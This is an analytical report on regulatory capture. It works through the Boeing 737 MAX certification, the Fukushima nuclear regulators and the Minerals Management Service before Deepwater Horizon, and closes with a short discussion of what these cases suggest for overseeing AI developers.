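But the 10% figure is based on the assumption that uncaptured agencies rarely suppress findings. Political leaders may want an awkward finding suppressed for their own reasons, such as diplomacy or an upcoming election. Suppose that half of the uncaptured decisions are made under political control, and that suppression is as common in those as under capture. The table starts with 1,000 hypothetical decisions and shows how many still fit as each piece of evidence is added.

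| Evidence so far | Capture | Political control | Ordinary tradeoff | Probability of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 400 | 400 | 20% |
| Rule matches industry's request | 160 | 200 | 200 | 29% |
| Agency suppressed a contrary finding | 96 | 120 | 20 | 41% |
| A company had asked for the suppression | 48 | 12 | 2 | 77% |

After the suppression comes to light, the probability of capture is only 41%, and political control is the most likely explanation. The suppressed finding is still strong evidence against an ordinary tradeoff, but it doesn't distinguish capture from political control because it is equally likely under both. If political control were the only alternative to capture, the suppression would leave the probability of capture at 29%.

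The last row adds a record showing that a company asked the agency to withhold the finding. Such a record is more likely under capture than under political control. In this example, we assume it would turn up in half of the remaining capture cases and a tenth of the others, which raises the probability of capture to 77%.

The answer also depends on the starting probability. An investigator who began at 5% instead of 20% would reach only 34% after the first two pieces of evidence, even if political control were impossible. Multiplying this way is valid only if each piece of evidence adds something new. If the agency suppressed the finding because the finding would have made the industry's preferred rule impossible to defend, the rule and the suppression are partly the same evidence, and the investigator should give the suppression less weight.

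### Questions for each case

For cases such as the Boeing 737 MAX and CAISI, the test comes down to these questions:

1. What should the agency have done, and what would show that this view of the public interest is wrong?
2. Did its policy or enforcement move away from that standard and towards what the industry wanted?
3. What did companies do to bring this about, and would the agency have acted differently without it?
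4. Did the agency's private findings match what it told the public?
5. Did it treat similar firms alike, and respond to outsiders' complaints as readily as to companies'?
6. Which rival explanation fits best, and what evidence fits capture but not that rival?
7. How much did the public lose, and did it happen repeatedly or only once?

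## How did the US aviation regulator let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying?

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners, Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases, a faulty sensor set off flight-control software that kept pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. After the first crash, FAA staff forecast about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software, but the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying.

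The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which drew on about 600,000 pages of records. It calls the FAA's poor oversight of Boeing "the pernicious result of regulatory capture". Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The records cited in the report are harder to dismiss than its conclusion, and they are detailed enough to apply the test for capture to this case.

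### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

The FAA lets a unit inside Boeing do part of its checking. Boeing employs the unit's members, but they legally represent the FAA when they decide whether a design meets the rules. The main argument for this is expertise. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* reports that the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers.

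In written answers to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA divided the certification of a large aircraft into four stages. It decides which rules apply, sets the plan and standards, has the design analysed and tested, and makes the final decision. It delegates mainly the analysis and testing, and across all aircraft it delegates about 94% of that work. Much of the work concerns routine matters such as seats, galleys and lavatories, so the FAA could delegate that share and still examine everything dangerous itself, if it chose the remaining 6% well.

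An international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents on the 737 MAX software that later caused the crashes, then passed it to Boeing's unit. The panel believed the design would probably have become safer if the FAA had stayed involved.

### How MCAS escaped full review

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX was an update of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Its larger engines, mounted in a different position, made it less stable in some conditions. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle of the oncoming air.

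Boeing had a strong financial reason not to draw attention to a new system. It had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each MAX if the FAA made pilots of the previous 737 train in a simulator before switching. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

The House committee traced what happened next through Boeing's records:

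- **November 2012.** In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing noted the result in at least six internal documents but has no record of telling the FAA, which the rules didn't require it to do.
- **June 2013.** Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, Speed Trim. Calling it new, they wrote, might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the employees who represented the FAA agreed.
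- **March 2016.** Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The committee couldn't tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.
- **June 2016.** After a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, an FAA representative at Boeing raised concerns about faulty sensor readings. His colleagues discounted them, and he didn't tell the FAA.

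Boeing never repeated its failure analysis after the redesign. Courthouse News, reporting on a timeline by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020), wrote that FAA staff involved in flight testing knew MCAS had changed, but the engineers responsible for certification did not. Boeing's silence explains much of what went wrong, but the FAA's offices also failed to share information with each other.

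The FAA decided how closely to examine MCAS based on Boeing's description of it, so delegation failed in a way that had little to do with how much of the work Boeing did. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classed the system as safety-critical, which would have brought closer scrutiny. The failure analysis covered a weaker version than the one Boeing sold. The people who should have alerted the FAA were Boeing employees, who had reason to worry about their careers. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its FAA representatives, 39% of those who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

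The FAA also kept using Boeing's description of MCAS after both crashes. It told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had never certified MCAS itself, only the flight control system, because MCAS was part of Speed Trim. Boeing's employees had settled on much the same wording in 2013.

### The forecast between the crashes

The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told them to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain didn't record this in the log, so the next crew had no warning. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down more than 20 times before it hit the sea. The airline's maintenance also drew criticism, because a mechanic had just fitted the faulty sensor and investigators rejected the photographs offered as proof of the repair.

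On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to handle a stabiliser that moves by itself. Staff had named MCAS in a draft and then deleted the name. The FAA later explained that the name might confuse pilots in an emergency because it wasn't in their documents. It wasn't there because the FAA had let Boeing remove it. The committee also asked whether Boeing had requested the deletion from the draft, and the FAA didn't address that in its written answer.

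In early December FAA staff estimated the remaining risk with the agency's standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. The House committee gives the result as more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths if nobody fixed MCAS. The forecast assumed:

- an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft
- one crew in 100 failing to respond correctly when MCAS activated wrongly
- the death of everyone on board in each crash

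The FAA predicted about 15 more fatal 737 MAX crashes over 30 years, according to the committee's report. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives 15.4 crashes over about 45 years. These figures work out to one crash every two or three years. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted 10 or fewer crashes in total.

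The decision to keep flying looks less reckless given how small the fleet still was. The FAA expected Boeing to fix MCAS by July 2019, about seven months away, and far fewer than the eventual 4,800 aircraft were flying. A rough estimate can assume an average of 400 aircraft, a twelfth of the full fleet. If the full fleet would have one crash every 24 months, the expected number of crashes before the fix is 7/24 × 1/12, or about 0.024. An official could see a 1-in-40 chance of a crash as tolerable for a few months, though many passengers presumably would not.

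But that number depends almost entirely on how often crews fail to recover from the fault. If one crew in ten failed, the expected number of crashes before July would be 0.24, and if half failed, it would be 1.2. Two Lion Air crews had met the fault in flight. One crashed, and the other recovered with a third pilot's help. If only one crew in 100 failed, there should be about 99 recoveries for every crash. Some recoveries may have gone unreported, but the one-in-100 assumption still looks far too optimistic, and Boeing's undisclosed simulator result was further evidence against it.

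In 2022 a National Academies of Sciences panel recommended 13 changes to the process behind the forecast. The FAA declined to discuss the 2018 analysis with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

The FAA told Congress that the forecast was not its "sole decision-making tool". Ali Bahrami, its head of aviation safety, told committee staff that he saw no serious warning signs in what the FAA learned about MCAS after the first crash, because the cockpit's design relied on pilots to step in. He also said he didn't know the details of the forecast. Meanwhile, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, bringing the fleet to 387. In February 2019, Bahrami and his colleagues told DeFazio that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off".

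The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed on 10 March. Two days later, after China, Britain, Germany and others had grounded the MAX, the FAA announced that its review had found "no systemic performance issues". On 13 March Boeing showed Bahrami that the two flights had followed similar paths, and told him that a part from the wreckage was consistent with MCAS having been active. Bahrami told the head of the agency that they needed to ground the fleet, and the FAA did so that afternoon.

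### How much of this was capture?

Certifying the MAX and keeping it in service need separate answers, because Boeing's part in the two decisions was different.

A reasonable standard for the certification is that someone independent of Boeing should have checked what a single failed sensor would do before MCAS flew with passengers. One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing had asked about this in 2015, so the standard does not rely on hindsight. Boeing steered the review away from MCAS, and its employees wrote down a commercial reason for doing so. Wei and colleagues count control of a regulator's information as a mechanism of capture, so the certification fits their definition.

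Sam Graves and Garret Graves, the senior Republicans on the House committee and its aviation subcommittee, read the same events differently. They said that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions behind its decisions needed re-evaluation (Air Freight News, *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement*, 2020). In 2021 the Department of Transportation OIG agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But that is a weak defence when the process lets a company decide what its regulator sees, and the same audit found that the process didn't make Boeing's delegated staff independent enough.

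Lack of capacity is a better rival explanation. The auditors found that engineers in the FAA's Boeing office struggled to combine certification with oversight, and Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reports that the agency was short of engineering resources. This helps explain why nobody at the FAA connected the separate pieces of information, but not why managers overruled specialists who had already done the work. Several career officials described managers doing this at Boeing's request, and the House committee cites a dispute over lightning protection on Boeing's 787. Managers can have good reasons to overrule staff, but here the specialists thought the design was potentially unsafe and broke FAA rules.

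In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff from February 2020, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry and 49% thought it wouldn't address safety concerns. Many believed that their leaders were "overly concerned with achieving the business-oriented outcomes of industry stakeholders". The crashes had already happened by then, which may have affected the answers.

The FAA also pointed to delegation requirements that Congress imposed in a 2018 law, but that law could not have affected the MAX's certificate, which was issued in 2017. Even where Congress required delegation, an investigator would still have to ask whether manufacturers had lobbied for it.

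The case for capture is weaker for the decision to keep the MAX in service. Dow Jones' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* (2019) reports that the forecast implied a substantially greater risk than the FAA or Boeing admitted publicly, which is evidence against an honest, open tradeoff. But the committee produced no document in which Boeing asked the FAA not to ground the aircraft. In January 2019 a Boeing vice president emailed Bahrami to arrange a call about Lion Air, and the committee couldn't establish whether they spoke. Days later the vice president's deputy proposed the lightest level of pilot training on MCAS. The FAA agreed to evaluate the proposal but warned that it might not qualify, which suggests the agency wasn't fully deferring to Boeing.

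Bahrami's career is a reason to suspect industry influence. He left the FAA in 2013 for a trade group that represents Boeing and returned as head of safety in July 2017, four months after the MAX's certification. His faith in pilots as a backup may have come from the industry, but many aviation engineers share it. Officials who had approved the aircraft may also have been reluctant to admit a mistake, even without pressure from Boeing.

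| Part of the test | Certifying the MAX | Keeping it in service |
|---|---|---|
| The public was worse off | Yes | Yes, though the forecast made the short-term risk look small |
| The decision suited Boeing | Yes | Yes |
| Boeing helped cause it | Yes, by playing down MCAS and withholding a test result | Not shown |
| Capture explains it better than the rivals do | Partly; short staffing and poor communication also contributed | No; trust in pilots or fear of admitting a mistake fits as well |

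Carpenter and Moss would also require evidence of repeated failures and deliberate action by the company. The dispute over the 787 suggests a pattern, as does an investigation by the Senate Commerce Committee under a Republican chairman. The committee found that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reactions during the MAX's recertification. This was after both crashes, when the FAA had stopped delegating any of the review of the new software.

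The certification therefore looks like capture, though probably what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, where the regulation is still worth having. The FAA's *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) reports one passenger death on US airlines in over 90 million flights during the previous ten years. The figure excludes the two crashes, which happened abroad, and certification is only one reason for the low death rate. Still, this record is a good reason to repair the system instead of scrapping it.

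### Reform, the door plug and the return of delegation

The House inquiry led to bipartisan legislation, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report* (2021) notes. That legislation, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, became law in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including about systems that act without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and must check assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates findings on critical new features. These provisions closely match what went wrong with MCAS. But the Department of Transportation OIG still lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open, including an update to the rule on adding new technology to old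 aircraft models.

The FAA had separately stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft matches its approved design. It took over this task for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In August 2023, officials tried to return the task to Boeing. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that they had used no objective criteria, that problems in 737 inspections were increasing, and that they had based the 787 decision on three inspections.

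In January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. The aircraft had left the factory without the bolts that should have held the plug in place. The accident halted the return of certification to Boeing. It also suggests that ending delegation does not solve the problem, because FAA inspectors were signing the certificate for every new MAX at the time. An inspector who sees only the finished aircraft can miss a fault, just as Boeing's own staff can.

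From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that both had produced "comparable production quality findings" over eight months, and it returned certification to Boeing for all new MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July. The comparison is an improvement on three inspections, but Boeing knew about it, and matching results can't reveal defects that both sides miss.

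The change doesn't let Boeing approve new designs by itself. But the FAA had already renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years in May 2025, so Boeing employees still do much of the design checking. The FAA lost track of MCAS at that stage.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers also do most of the testing of their own products, and outside testers usually depend on the access a developer grants. Something close to the MCAS failure could therefore happen with AI. A developer might give testers one version of a model and release a more capable one, call a major change a routine update, or withhold an alarming internal result because no rule requires disclosure. It might also assume that a human supervisor will catch the model's mistakes, without checking how quickly people notice them. Retesting after major changes and requiring developers to disclose bad results would help with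 AI for the same reasons as with aircraft.

AI oversight is in one respect weaker than the arrangement that failed at Boeing. Boeing's delegated staff had a legal duty to the FAA, even if some of them neglected it, while an AI developer's safety testers generally have no such duty to any regulator.

Another difference is that aviation regulators have far more accident data than anyone estimating the chance that an AI model will cause a disaster. They have about a century of crashes to learn from and millions of similar flights every year. Even so, one bad assumption about pilots could make the FAA's forecast wrong by a factor of ten or more. Crashes are also hard to hide, and investigators could match the two MAX flights within days, whereas people may never trace a cyberattack or a fraud to the AI model used in it.

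Finally, the FAA could ground the MAX with a single order, and foreign regulators could ground it without waiting for the FAA. CAISI has no power to withdraw a model. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers faster than an airline can ground a fleet, but nobody can recall every copy of a downloaded model. For a model like that, a warning that comes after release, as the FAA's forecast did, may come too late to help much.

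## What happened when one agency both promoted and policed nuclear power or oil drilling?

Until 1996, US law told the FAA to promote aviation as well as to keep it safe. Congress removed the promotional duty that year, so the agency that certified the 737 MAX two decades later no longer had a formal dual mandate. Two other regulators were still tied to promotion when disaster struck. Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power. The US Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue, and policed safety on the rigs. (CAISI is in a similar position inside the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business.)

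### What Japan's regulators left undone

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off almost all electric power at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Cooling failed, three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people left the evacuation zones. The Diet, Japan's parliament, set up its first independent inquiry. After more than 900 hours of interviews, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC, 2012) called the accident man-made and found that the regulators had become captives of the companies they regulated.

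One failure went back almost twenty years. In a station blackout, a plant loses both the outside grid and its own backup generators. Under a 1990 guideline from the Nuclear Safety Commission, a government body older than NISA, plants didn't need to prepare for a long one. When a working group reconsidered this in October 1992, the commission's secretariat asked the utilities to "write a composition" on why plants needn't prepare for blackouts of more than 30 minutes, according to The Japan Times' *Watchdog let utilities justify omitting nuclear plant power supply safety steps* (2012). TEPCO answered that plants would be safe enough if their operators controlled them properly. The commission included TEPCO's text in its report and asked for no new precautions, so TEPCO had in effect helped to write its own exemption. The commission's guides weren't legally binding, but utilities treated them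 as if they were, as the US regulator, the NRC, noted in a comparison of the two countries' rules.

The United States adopted a blackout rule in 1988, according to the Atomic Energy Society of Japan (AESJ). A similar rule in Japan would have made TEPCO plan for a blackout. But it might not have prevented the Fukushima accident, because most American plants only had to show that they could cope for four or eight hours, and the blackout in Japan lasted for days.

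In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission tightened its earthquake guidelines, and NISA asked every utility to check its plants against them. TEPCO promised a final report by June 2009, then internally postponed it to January 2016. NAIIC found that both TEPCO and NISA knew the plant needed reinforcing. TEPCO did none of this work on reactors 1 to 3, and NISA accepted the delay because it regarded the checks as voluntary.

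NISA and TEPCO also knew by 2006 that a tsunami rising above the plant's ground level would cut off all power. NISA could see that TEPCO was putting off a response, but didn't clearly order it to act. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, well above the 10-metre level of the main reactor buildings. TEPCO didn't give NISA that figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami hit.

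After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US regulators required every nuclear plant to keep equipment and train staff for a total loss of power. NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator, learned of these measures but never passed them on to the utilities. NAIIC, the Japanese parliament's inquiry into the Fukushima accident, thought NISA might have prevented the accident if it had passed them on and required something similar.

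Japan's Supreme Court, however, ruled in June 2022 that the state didn't owe evacuees damages. It reasoned that even if the government had ordered defences against the tsunami officials could have foreseen, those defences would probably have failed because the actual tsunami was much larger. That is a good argument about seawalls but a weaker one about the blackout measures, since batteries and generators on high ground would have been useful whatever the height of the wave.

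### Why a new precaution looked like a confession

TEPCO fought new safety rules through the utilities' association. According to NAIIC, it did so because the work needed to comply could keep existing reactors shut, which was expensive, and because a new rule would contradict what TEPCO had said about the safety of its plants, including in court.

The regulators had much the same problem, because they had approved those plants. If a regulator told a court in 1995 that a plant was safe without a seawall, and then ordered a seawall in 2005, the residents' lawyers would ask what had made the plant safe for the ten years in between. The regulator could reply that knowledge had improved and that a small remaining risk was worth reducing, but only if it had admitted all along that some risk remained. The Japanese government and TEPCO had told the public that such accidents would not happen in Japan.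 After that, any safety improvement looked like evidence that the plants already running were unsafe, which gave officials a reason not to reduce the risk.

NAIIC adds that when TEPCO planned for severe accidents, it sought to manage the risk of shutdowns and lost lawsuits, not the risk of harm to people living nearby. Rothstein and colleagues would call shutdowns and lost lawsuits institutional risks. TEPCO itself listed defects in its severe-accident and tsunami measures among the root causes of the accident in its interim report of December 2012, *Reassessment of Fukushima Nuclear Accident and Outline of Nuclear Safety Reform Plan*.

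The commission wanted new rules to apply to old reactors as well, but it worried that regulators might avoid writing rules they knew would close plants. It therefore asked for a clear line, drawn in advance, between reactors that must close and those that may use a second-best fix.

### The planted questions

Kyushu Electric asked employees and contractors to send messages supporting a restart of its Genkai nuclear plant to a television programme about the plant. After a member of the Diet raised this in July 2011, utilities admitted to similar efforts at earlier public meetings and suggested that the government had been involved. METI's minister appointed a panel of lawyers under Takashi Oizumi (2011), a former senior prosecutor. The panel examined 41 events and found improper requests by officials at five plants.

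| Plant and date | What officials asked the utility to do | What the utility did |
|---|---|---|
| Genkai, October 2005 | Bring its own people and have them speak in favour | 96 of the 626 people attending were utility employees or associates |
| Ikata, June 2006 | The same, with prepared texts if it liked | 10 of the 15 speakers were people it had asked to speak |
| Onagawa, October 2006 (three meetings) | Place its people in every block of seats | It aimed to fill 100 of the 200 seats at each meeting |
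| Hamaoka, August 2007 | Fill the seats and hand out written questions | It refused to script questions, but asked about ten residents to say what they thought |
| Tomari, August 2008 | Have people ready to speak for nuclear power | It asked residents who already held such views to put questions |

NISA officials made the first four sets of requests. The fifth came from METI's energy agency, whose job was to promote nuclear power. Before the Ikata event, Shikoku Electric held a planning meeting with NISA. The company's notes from that meeting list three keys to success: turnout, supporters who spoke well, and a way to hold down the opponents' shouting.

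Most of the meetings were about using fuel that contains recycled plutonium. At Genkai, Ikata and Hamaoka, the government had already issued the permit, so nothing a resident said could affect the safety review. But the utilities also needed the consent of local governments, and everyone involved saw a successful meeting as a step towards getting it. The local authorities at all three places later agreed, though nobody has shown that the planted speakers persuaded them.

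The Onagawa meetings were more troubling, because their subject was earthquake safety. In August 2005 an earthquake shut down all three reactors there, and some of the shaking exceeded the plant's design standard. At the meetings, NISA explained to residents why it had let the plant run again. The panel concluded that officials spread utility people around the hall to create the impression that a certain share of the residents accepted the explanation.

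Officials feared that opponents would do all the talking while ordinary residents stayed silent. That fear may have been reasonable, but they could have addressed it honestly by having a moderator take written questions in advance, as the panel suggested. According to The Japan Times' *Panel confirms fix was in at nuclear public meetings* (2011), Oizumi said that NISA's publicity director didn't seem to realise he was doing anything wrong. The panel found no specific orders from senior officials. The causes it named included the habit of putting promoters and regulators on the same stage and a preoccupation with how the meetings looked. In October 2011 METI disciplined staff and banned one-sided requests to utilities.

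### Was NISA a captive or a partner?

The meetings are an unusually clear case of perception management, but they are weaker evidence of capture than they look, because the regulator made the requests to the companies. At Hamaoka, someone inside Chubu Electric objected that planting questions was absolutely unacceptable, and the NISA official was displeased when the company refused. The utilities had mostly planned to recruit supporters anyway, though, and the panel described the regulator and the utilities as relying on each other.

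That fits a remark by NISA's spokesman, Hidehiko Nishiyama, quoted in The Washington Times (2011) about a month after the accident. He said officials had believed that "the same group that both promotes and regulates the industry" would maintain safety. Kurokawa, who chaired NAIIC, and Ninomiya later wrote of collusion between the industry, the ministries and the regulators. Collusion isn't quite the same as capture, since partners may want the same thing without either having influenced the other.

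Capture is easier to establish for the safety rules. The utilities lobbied to delay or soften them, the regulators looked for compromises, and there is documentary evidence in the blackout case. NISA lacked expertise, and its inspections followed a fixed schedule with no surprise visits. But it didn't need much expertise to pass on an American safety measure or to tell a company to finish work that was years late.

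The more serious rival explanation is a shared belief in nuclear power. Politicians, officials and business leaders had pursued it together as national policy since the oil shocks of the 1970s, and an official who believed Japan needed reactors might have let TEPCO's deadlines slip without any pressure from TEPCO. NAIIC's foreword extends this explanation to Japanese society, blaming decades of one-party rule, lifetime employment and promotion by seniority. GEPR (2012), a Japanese energy policy site, replied that capture is a term from economics and clearly isn't a phenomenon "made in Japan". The objection is fair, since Boeing's hometown regulators worked under none of those conditions.

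The blackout guideline was probably a case of capture, and the earthquake delay looks like one too. TEPCO's late disclosure of its worst tsunami estimate also suggests information capture, although NISA already knew enough to act.

### The Minerals Management Service and the Gulf

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded while its crew was finishing BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died (Graham and Reilly, 2011, *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly*), and oil escaped for 87 days. Graham and Reilly chaired a presidential commission that concluded the disaster was foreseeable and preventable.

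MMS had a dual mandate more literally than NISA did. According to Grossman (2011), the Reagan administration created it in 1982 to expand offshore drilling, and it also collected lease and royalty payments. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports that the commission wrote that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", in tension with its safety duties.

The agency's staff were close to the industry. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010) reports that inspectors from the Lake Charles office in Louisiana admitted to accepting meals and entry to shooting contests from companies they inspected. Two of them flew to a college football game on a private plane with an oil contractor's manager. When a friend at an oil company emailed one inspector about bribes, the inspector replied that he accepted "gifts" only from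 good friends he "wouldn't write up anyway". The district manager said that inspectors and oil workers had grown up in the same towns and hunted together. "Obviously, we're all oil industry," he said. If these ties affected the inspections, this was a clear case of cultural capture.

One inspector negotiated for a job with Island Operating Company, an offshore contractor, while he was inspecting its platforms. He recorded 16 violations in 47 inspections of those platforms before the talks began, and none in four inspections during the talks. At his earlier rate, he would have found about 1.4 violations on average in four inspections, and about a quarter of the time he would have found none by chance. He plainly had a conflict of interest, but four inspections are too few to show that he went easy on his future employer.

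The Inspector General also heard that companies had filled in inspection forms for inspectors to sign. Investigators checked 556 files and couldn't establish any fraud. The gift-taking had dropped sharply after January 2007, when MMS fired a regional supervisor, Donald Howard. He had accepted about $6,700 worth of hunting trips and other gifts from the drilling contractor Rowan. He later improperly signed a letter, apparently at Rowan's request, ordering the company to salvage a sunken rig. The letter appeared to be integral to a $90 million insurance claim. This is the clearest example in the record of a favour given in return for gifts, and insurers were the likely losers.

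An earlier report by the Inspector General, from 2008, covered the staff in Colorado who collected the government's royalties in the form of oil and gas and then sold the fuel. Nearly a third of them had accepted gifts from oil companies, though their work had nothing to do with rig safety.

#### Rules that nobody had written

None of these gifts had any known connection with the Macondo well. In its section on regulatory failures, which a law blog reposted as *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011), the commission found that MMS let the industry decide many critical parts of drilling without review. For example, MMS had no rule requiring a negative-pressure test, in which a crew lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether oil or gas leaks in past the cement, and no procedure for conducting one. The crew at Macondo misread this test, which contributed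 greatly to the blowout. MMS also had no detailed rules for testing the cement.

MMS was badly short of inspectors. An Interior Department review in 2010 counted 55 for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, or one for every 54, compared with one for every five on the Pacific coast. But more inspectors probably wouldn't have prevented the Deepwater Horizon blowout, because there was no rule on negative-pressure tests for them to enforce at the time.

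MMS had no rule partly because it lacked engineers who understood deepwater drilling as well as the companies did. It filled the gap by adopting standards from the American Petroleum Institute, which was also the industry's main lobbyist. The Oil Spill Commission's *Deep Water* (2011) concluded that the lobbying compromised the institute's role in setting safety standards. In 1991 MMS proposed that companies adopt formal systems for managing safety. The industry preferred a voluntary standard, and MMS didn't make such systems compulsory until October 2010, six months after the explosion.

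The commission refused to blame MMS alone. It found that industry, members of Congress and several administrations had resisted or failed to support stricter rules and the money to enforce them. Industry's part in this seems to be regulatory capture, mostly at levels above the inspectors who took shotguns and football tickets. Apart from industry's influence, politicians wanted cheap oil and the revenue from it, as did many voters.

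| What went wrong at MMS | Capture | Lack of capacity | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts and job talks | Likely, though no effect on safety is proven | Little | Small towns where everyone knew each other |
| Few inspectors | In part, where industry opposed funding | Yes | Congress and several administrations |
| No rule on key well tests | In part, through industry standards | Yes, too few deepwater experts | Years without a major accident |

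### Splitting the agencies

In all of these cases, the government's main remedy was to separate promotion from safety, which the United States had already tried with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and licensed reactors. Congress abolished it in 1974, and in January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over its safety work and a different agency took over development.

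Four years later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's commission on the accident found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, which had kept many of its predecessor's staff. Japan, too, created its Nuclear Safety Commission in 1978 to take safety away from the body that promoted nuclear power, yet this was the commission whose secretariat asked the utilities to write their composition.

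NAIIC knew that renaming the regulator wouldn't be enough, so it asked for one with open records of its dealings with companies, members the Diet would choose from an outside panel's list, and a strict ban on staff returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power. In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry instead of METI, replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission. Its 2013 rules cover tsunamis, long blackouts and severe accidents, and apply to existing plants. In November 2024 the authority formally rejected a reactor for the first time, at Tsuruga, because it couldn't rule out an active fault underneath.

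NISA never did anything comparable, so the split clearly changed something. But thirteen years after the accident, Kiyoshi Kurokawa said that "nothing in Japan has changed much", according to the industry forum JAIF. A ten-year review from International House of Japan (2026) describes a tendency to treat strict rules as "homework" and to mistake compliance for safety. If so, tougher rules can bring back some of the old complacency, because a utility that has met every rule has no obvious reason to look for dangers the rules missed.

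Between 2010 and 2011, the Interior Department split MMS into an office that collected revenue, a bureau that leased the seabed, and a bureau that policed safety. MMS's interim successor investigated the Deepwater Horizon spill with the Coast Guard, and their report mainly blamed BP and its contractors. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, complained in *Government Report on Deepwater Horizon Spill Fails to Recognize Its Own Responsibility* (2011) that the agency had not acknowledged its own role. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the safety bureau's reorganisation still hadn't fixed long-standing weaknesses in how it investigated accidents and enforced its rules. The bureau issued stricter rules on well control that year, and the next administration relaxed them in 2019.

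Reorganisation seems to remove one reason for leniency, the wish to see the industry grow. But it doesn't supply expertise, and it can't protect a regulator from the politicians who appoint its leaders.

### Did the stricter regulators overcorrect?

Fear of blame can also make an agency too strict, especially if it gets no credit for cheap electricity. Critics of the NRC point out that utilities never finished any of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1978. But some of those orders came before the NRC began operating. Growth in electricity demand had also slowed and borrowing had become expensive, so it is hard to tell how many reactors the regulator stopped.

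The best evidence of overcorrection comes from Japan, which ran no reactors from September 2013 to August 2015. Electricity prices rose as utilities bought imported fuel instead. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that the higher prices led people to cut back on heating, and that this killed more people than the accident had. The new regulator was only partly responsible for the shutdown, since the closures began before it existed and courts and local governments also kept reactors shut. Much of the delay came from bringing old plants up to a standard that NISA should have required years earlier, so if the estimate is right, NISA was arguably responsible for some of those deaths.

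Both countries have since tried to speed things up. A 2024 US law required the NRC to rewrite its mission so that it wouldn't unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation limits. In another order the same day, he directed the Energy Department to approve certain test reactors without an NRC licence. That department also funds and promotes reactor development, so one agency is again responsible for both promoting these reactors and overseeing their safety.

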